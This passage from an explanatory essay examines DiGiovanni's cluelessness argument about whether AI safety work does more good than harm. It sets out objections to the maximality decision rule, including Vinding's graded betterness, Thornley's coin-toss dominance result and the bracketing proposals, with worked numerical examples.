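Lowering only the value of the benevolent outcome, to 0.2, gives −0.0122. The result becomes positive when that value rises above 1.42. The benevolent future has to be about twice as good as the rogue AI future because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to the benevolent future.

The sign can also flip if the intervention backfires. In another pair of cases, the values stay the same, but the rogue AI outcome becomes half a percentage point more likely instead of half a percentage point less likely, and the total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. In a third pair, the intervention cuts the chance of rogue AI by 0.2 percentage points in both cases. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to the benevolent outcome, but −0.0003 if most of it goes to "anything else", which has a negative value here.

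Agreeing on which outcomes are better doesn't remove the problem. In a simpler example, DiGiovanni supposes that an intervention moves 10 points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If rogue AI is worth 0, benevolent humans 1 and malevolent humans −0.5, the intervention raises expected value by 0.095. If rogue AI is worth 0.9 instead, the intervention lowers expected value by 0.004, although the order of the outcomes is the same.

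These results depend on the ranges, none of which DiGiovanni derives from data. Someone who is confident that a future run by rogue AI would be nearly worthless, and that the intervention makes it less likely, would exclude some of the negative cases. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill are more optimistic. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable representor contains even one function on which spending $100 on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. His model illustrates how this could happen, but it doesn't establish how wide the ranges should be.

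### Conflict between AI systems

DiGiovanni says less about conflict. In a story that accompanies the model, an altruist wonders whether safety work might intensify an AI race and lead to a war fought with new weapons of mass destruction. The altruist also worries about commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves to demands or threats before their rivals do, and about effects on distant agents whose decisions are correlated with ours. These are further consequences that the altruist can't add up. DiGiovanni doesn't use maximality to compare particular ways of preventing conflict or promoting cooperation between AIs.

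Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) don't either, in *Winning isn't enough*, an essay about whether good results can show which beliefs and decision rules are rational. They argue that a method's past success is a poor guide here, because nobody observes the long-run results of AI safety work, and a permanent disaster would leave no chance to try something else. They do mention a version of maximality for sequences of choices, in which a person works out which complete plans are permissible, picks one and follows it.

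### Objections to the empirical premise

One objection is that if we have no idea whether unknown effects favour A or B, perhaps we should treat them as cancelling out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration upsets any such balance, because the discovery is also evidence about what remains undiscovered, and the reasons for becoming more optimistic and more pessimistic are unlikely to match exactly.

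In DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, a participant challenged him with the urn of biased coins, where the right degree of belief is exactly one half. He accepted that verdict but added that we can have general reasons, such as biases in how we come to notice things, to expect unknown possibilities to be lopsided even when we can't name any of them. He builds a representor by setting probabilities much as a precise Bayesian would, but where the choice between several functions seems arbitrary, he includes them all. The participant then asked whether those biases justify only a limited amount of imprecision, which matters because a limited range might not reach zero.

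DiGiovanni has another reply to the objection from forecasting records. Geopolitical surprises, he argues, are mostly variations on familiar mechanisms, whereas superintelligent AI and space colonisation may involve quite different ones. He said in the *AMA* that even if AI made forecasts several years ahead much more accurate, he would see no reason to expect forecasts about the far future to become precise enough.

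DiGiovanni gives a similar answer to the argument that an altruist in 1800 could have done well by promoting peace and careful reflection, so the same strategy might work now. He accepts this as weak evidence, but he thinks the strategy would have worked then because the next two centuries still depended on ordinary human societies.

DiGiovanni also draws the opposite lesson from history, because people who tried to improve the world often missed something that reversed the apparent value of their work. For example, early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. A participant in the session objected that people had discussed this danger for years but misjudged its size, and that effective altruists' recent debates have mostly refined ideas they already had in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that many of these people knew of the danger only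 coarsely, and so gave it too little weight. That fits his definition of unawareness, but it also makes the historical claim harder to test, since almost any serious misjudgement could count as coarse awareness.

One objection is that the same argument would undermine everyday decisions. People reasonably eat sandwiches even though no one can list every way a sandwich might kill them. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches affect bodies and have a long record of eating them safely, but we have neither that kind of understanding nor a track record for the far future. A critic in the 2026 essay competition replied that trusting this record also requires going beyond the evidence, and that if induction works for a new geopolitical situation, it should provide at least some guidance about the far future.

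EA Forum's *CFP* (2026), the call for entries, lists DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton as the judges. They received 76 essays and did not award the special prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or original solution. Their decision is weak evidence that the arguments under discussion hold up, because two of the judges had written those arguments.

DiGiovanni later corrected what he saw as misreadings. He had claimed only that our estimates of the far future are far less precise than our estimates of everyday matters, not that the far future differs in kind. In his view, two actions become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He says that our information about unknown drawbacks is ambiguous, not that we have none, and he does not rely on the mere possibility that such drawbacks exist.

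This makes the empirical premise a judgement about degree, and we have no way to measure the degree. DiGiovanni grants that people don't literally have sets of probability functions in their heads, but he thinks informal judgements of imprecision are good enough. His critics can fairly ask why we should trust informal judgements about imprecision but not about whether an AI safety project does more good than harm.

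He said in the *AMA* that enough information and a good enough theory would, in principle, end cluelessness, and that sufficiently advanced AI might supply them. He guessed that people are already slightly less clueless than they were centuries ago, mainly because living through rapid AI progress helps them reason about what will shape the far future.

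## Does maximality permit too much?

DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on both maximality and wide representors, and many of his critics object to maximality. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced three winners of the August 2026 essay competition on his argument. All three essays bear on how to choose when probability functions disagree.

### One dissenting function

Magnus Vinding objects that a single probability function can block a preference that all the others support. Suppose an action's EV, compared with doing nothing, ranges from just below 0 to 1,000,000. Maximality treats the two options as incomparable, however high the upper end is. In Vinding's most extreme example, a group of sentient beings faces lifelong torture, and the action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. E-admissibility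 also permits doing nothing, and Gamma-maximin requires it, because the action has the slightly lower minimum.

Now suppose a little more evidence lifts the bottom of the range from just below 0 to just above it. Maximality then requires the action, even though all the earlier evidence in its favour left the verdict unchanged. So the verdict can depend on exactly where the range ends, yet DiGiovanni himself says the endpoints are vague.

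Vinding finds the same problem in everyday choices. We can't rule out every strange possibility. We might, for example, live in a simulation where ordinary safety precautions do more harm than good. If the representor gives such possibilities enough weight, maximality doesn't favour taking precautions. If it gives them less weight, maximality favours precautions when we count only their near-term effects. As we look further ahead, the range widens, and this preference vanishes abruptly when the range crosses zero. Clifton suggests that "better" may be vague, which would blur the boundary, though people would still have to draw an arbitrary line when they act.

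Vinding's alternative is to let betterness come in degrees. When an action's range of EVs includes zero, its degree of betterness over doing nothing is

D = midpoint of the range / half the width of the range.

D is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below. If the range spans zero, D is the share of the range above zero minus the share below.

Suppose an AI pause has a probability *p* of helping that lies between 0.45 and 0.65, and that success would do 1 unit of good and failure 1 unit of harm. The EV is *p* − (1 − *p*), so it runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The midpoint is 0.1 and half the width is 0.2, so D = 0.5. The extra signatures on the open letter, which left maximality's verdict unchanged, would raise D to about 0.73. This example doesn't establish whether a pause is wise, because nobody has derived the range from data and the stakes may be unequal.

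To compare two actions when neither dominates, Vinding subtracts the midpoint of one action's range from the midpoint of the other's and divides by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. An action with a range of −1 to 100 is then better than one with a range of −100 to 1 to degree 0.98. Maximality leaves the two actions incomparable if the probability functions disagree about which is better.

One defence of maximality is that a representor contains no information beyond what its functions agree on. A commenter on the essay argued that each function is just one acceptable way of filling in what we don't know, so no function counts for more than another and the number on each side doesn't matter. Vinding replied that we can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, so it would be surprising if plausibility had only two levels. If he is right, part of the problem is representing belief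 as a plain set, and a better decision rule would need a richer description of belief.

Clifton's main formal objection is that comparing midpoints violates independence, the principle that adding the same background consequences to two options should not change which is better. Vinding accepted this and gave an example with four probability functions and a background whose EVs on them are −1, −1, 1 and 1:

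| Option | EV on each function | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A is better without the background and B is better with it, although the difference between them under each probability function stays the same. Vinding replied that this may be acceptable if what matters is the range of total outcomes, and that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking anyway. They are still a serious problem for an altruist, because the choice between two charities could depend on beliefs about events in a distant galaxy that neither choice affects.

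In his comments as a judge, Clifton mentions another version, which takes the midpoint of the differences in EV between two options. In the table, those differences are 1, −1, −1 and 1 with or without the background, so the options tie both times. But this version can produce cycles. If three options have EVs of (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) on three functions, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each time with a midpoint of 0.5. Clifton is not sure that this rules the version out. Mogensen had a more basic doubt. Whether to prefer A to B looks like a yes-or-no question, so he wanted to know what a degree of betterness means.

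DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the objection to maximality, but he thinks the endpoints are too vague for Vinding's measure to help. When he tries to weigh all the consequences of a real strategy, he sees no reason to think either endpoint is further from zero than the other. This vagueness is a serious problem when long-run effects are included. If a donation certainly saves one life and its other effects range from a million lives lost to a million saved, D is one millionth. Lowering either endpoint by more than two lives would make D negative.

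Vinding answers that a graded rule leaves fewer cases unclear than maximality does, and that comparing the most promising strategy with the worst one should give a clear result. His candidates for the most promising strategy are research that improves our estimates, and building up money and committed people for later use. DiGiovanni replies that any concrete way of pursuing these strategies could have large unintended effects, including on which futures become permanent. Vinding has a good case that maximality ignores differences that could matter. But his measure helps an altruist choose only if we can say something about the shape of the range, and DiGiovanni and his critics already disagreed about whether we can before anyone proposed a new rule.

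### What a coin toss adds

Maximality also permits nowhere-optimal actions, such as option C in the earlier example, which pays 40 for sure. But it forbids C if the person can toss a fair coin between A, which pays 100 if X happens, and B, which pays 100 if it doesn't. If X has probability *p* and the coin has nothing to do with X, the toss has an EV of

½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

on every function, so it dominates C.

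More generally, suppose the set of actions is finite (or compact, a technical condition that covers some infinite sets), and the representor is convex (it contains every weighted average of its functions) and closed (it includes its boundary). Then every nowhere-optimal action is dominated by some mixed action, which is a plan that picks among actions by lottery. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the same actions, as long as the person can choose any lottery.

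The result follows from the minimax theorem. If N is nowhere-optimal, some action beats it on each function, though not always the same action. The theorem says that

min over *p* of max over *m* of [EVₚ(*m*) − EVₚ(N)] = max over *m* of min over *p* of [EVₚ(*m*) − EVₚ(N)],

where *m* is any mixed action. The left side is positive because something always beats N. The right side is therefore positive too, which means that a single mixed action beats N on every function.

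If the representor isn't convex, an option can be nowhere-optimal even though no lottery beats it at every probability. Suppose the representor contained only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and C paid 60. C would be nowhere-optimal, because B is worth 70 at 0.3 and A is worth 70 at 0.7. But no lottery between A and B would beat C at both probabilities, because it would have to pick A less than a quarter of the time to beat C at 0.3 and more than three quarters of the time to beat it at 0.7. If the representor also contained all the probabilities in between, C would no longer be nowhere-optimal, because it has the highest EV at 0.5.

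Elliott Thornley used this result in the essay that won first place. He imagines someone who can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 if X is false, or save one life for sure. The probability of X could be anything from below 0.01 to above 0.99, so neither gamble dominates saving the one life. Tossing a coin to choose between the gambles does dominate it, because the EV is 50 lives whatever the probability of X. If dominance justifies a preference, then DiGiovanni is wrong that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. Thornley also thinks it seems wrong to save only the one life even when there is no coin to toss.

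He turns this into the rule of choosing a somewhere-uniquely-optimal action, meaning one that has the highest EV, with no ties, on at least one function in the representor. Nothing can dominate such an action, since every other action has lower EV on that function. To find one, a person can take the probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers, maximise EV, and adjust a probability slightly to break any tie. Thornley concludes that clueless people end up almost where they began, picking a probability function and maximising EV.

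He later accepted that "almost" might overstate it, because the rule lets people use different functions for different decisions. In Elga's case of the two bets, refusing the first is uniquely best if H is likely, and refusing the second is uniquely best if H is unlikely. Someone who applies the rule one bet at a time may therefore still refuse both, turning down a sure $5.

The rule also leaves many strategic choices open. Suppose someone can support an AI pause, oppose it or do nothing, with the same probabilities and stakes as before and a small cost to campaigning. Supporting the pause is uniquely best at a probability of 0.65, opposing it at 0.45, and doing nothing near 0.5, so Thornley's rule permits all three.

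To rule actions out, Thornley proposed comparing each with its "flanking variants". He asked whether careful reflection on our present evidence could convince us that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. Presumably it couldn't, so he inferred that giving $5 is nowhere-optimal. A commenter pointed out that an action can fail this test and still tie for best, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. If C paid exactly 50 in the earlier example, it would tie with A and B at a probability of 0.5 and be worse than one of them at every other probability, yet no lottery would dominate it. Thornley then asked instead whether reflection could lead us to judge that an action has the highest EV, alone or tied. He still thinks the answer for the $5 donation is no, but admits that this question is much harder.

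Clifton called the argument neat, but it did not change his mind about cluelessness. He wrote that being best on one function is weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible on another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be better on another. He would not let such weak support override other moral views. Thornley replied that an action can be wrong by the standard of impartial consequences and still permissible once other moral views are taken into account.

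Clifton also doubts that people can tell which actions are somewhere-optimal, because they could follow so many slightly different policies. Even "donate everything now" has alternatives that differ from it by a millisecond. Thornley accepts that very fine distinctions cause problems but thinks people can be forgiven for ignoring them.

The coin toss raises another doubt, because someone who prefers it to C knows that, however the coin lands, they will face a choice between C and an option they don't prefer to C. Clifton would like a rule that never requires this preference. Adding probability functions on which the coin and X are linked is one way to get such a rule. If the probability of X is 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, the coin plan is worth only 30, so it no longer dominates C. But Thornley objects that no amount of reflection would lead anyone to believe in such a link. The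 coin therefore raises the same conflict as Hare's two boxes, between what looks better now and what the person expects to think after learning more.

### Choosing among permitted actions

Some critics object mainly that maximality rules out too few options. DiGiovanni gives the example of kicking a puppy. The kick might outrage a bystander who works on AI safety and make them work harder, which could make human extinction less likely or, if their work backfires, more likely. If those effects are large and imprecise enough, maximality permits the kick.

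The obvious answer is to use other moral reasons, such as a rule against cruelty, but these are difficult to combine with impartial consequentialism. A popular method for handling moral uncertainty is to score each action on every moral view and average the scores, weighted by confidence in each view. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in a view that gives the kick a value between −1,000 and 1,000, and 10% in a view that gives it −100. The average runs from −910 to 890, so the two options stay incomparable. Letting the second view break the tie avoids this, but critics object that tie-breaking can ignore how much is at stake when there are more than two options.

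Bracketing offers a reason to act that is still about consequences. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose basing decisions on the effects we are not clueless about. DiGiovanni is one of the co-authors. They divide the consequences among beneficiaries, which can be people, shorter stretches of people's lives, or regions of space and time. The table adapts their version of Mogensen's charity example. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that they run out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish and between 0.2 and 0.8 after one to the malaria charity. (The paper's range starts at 0.3, but then bed nets could never be better for future generations.)

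| Beneficiary | Value of bed nets | Value of a wish | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Bed nets |
| Child who wants a wish | 0 | 1 | Wish |
| Future generations | −70 to 20 | 5 | Neither |
| All three together | −60 to 30 | 6 | Neither |

Bottom-up bracketing sets aside each beneficiary for whom neither option is clearly better, then adds up the rest. That leaves the two children, and bed nets win by 10 to 1. Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups of beneficiaries whose combined welfare is clearly higher under one option. The only such group here is the same two children, so the result is the same.

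The two methods can disagree. In a case that Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, discusses, the probability of an event could be anything from 0 to 1, and two options give three people these amounts:

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

A is better for the first person whatever happens. It is better for the second only if the event's probability is above two thirds, and for the third only if it is below one third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets aside the second and third people and picks A. But the total is 20 under B and 11 under A whether or not the event happens, so top-down bracketing picks B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method for this reason.

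Impartial Partially, the pseudonymous author who shared second place with Vinding, defends the bottom-up choice on the view that altruistic reasons come from individuals. The first person could complain if we chose B, while neither of the others has a definite complaint against A. Mogensen replies that the verdict depends on how we pick out people. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under B, then choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would get nothing.

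Both methods can also rank options in a circle, which exposes people who follow them to money pumps. In response, Kollin and colleagues propose a version for sequences of choices that avoids giving up value for nothing. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future.

The more serious worry for altruists is that bracketing may also give no guidance. DiGiovanni points out that a bed net donation seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, with no clear balance between them. Clifton raises the case of a happy person who will exist only if we choose A. If not existing counts as zero, A is clearly better for that person, so bottom-up bracketing must count them, along with everyone whose existence depends on choosing B. The total may then be as unclear as before. The top-down method has a similar problem when its largest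 sets favor different options. Eating fewer animal products might help farmed animals but harm wild ones, and if farmed and wild animals belong to different largest sets, the method permits either choice.

DiGiovanni's metanormative bracketing applies the idea to moral views instead of beneficiaries. Each view combines a moral theory with standards for belief and a decision rule. The method looks for the largest sets of views that together favour one option, and rejects an option if it is worse according to all those sets. In the puppy case, he gives 90% of the weight to a clueless view and 5% each to ordinary conscience and a form of bracketing that counts only the puppy's welfare. Adding the clueless view to either of the others makes the options incomparable, so the largest set with a verdict contains just the other two, and both condemn the kick. When there are more options, he first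 removes the clearly worst ones and, where the views' scores are comparable, ranks the rest by how much they win or lose by, so stakes still matter.

The results can depend on how we count views. DiGiovanni describes an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product and must either leak it to the press or report it internally. The method permits both actions if she treats her morality as one consequentialist view and one virtue-based view, but only one action if she splits each view in two while keeping the same overall balance. In an essay listed in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Ameenah argues that the method needs a rule for dividing views, and that adding one undermines its case for near-term causes. Impartial Partially objects that a view with no preference of its own can still affect the result as part of a larger set, which fits badly with DiGiovanni's reason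 for setting such views aside.

This objection matters more for AI strategy, where the views that do give verdicts conflict, than for the puppy, where cruelty is wrong under any sensible way of dividing views. DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing plausibly favours near-term causes, because he finds the reasons behind precise beliefs about the far future too weak to make the enormous stakes decisive. But he suggests that bracketing might require someone to give a friend on an AI company's safety team urgent advice based on the long-run view, because doing so would lose little by the other views' standards.
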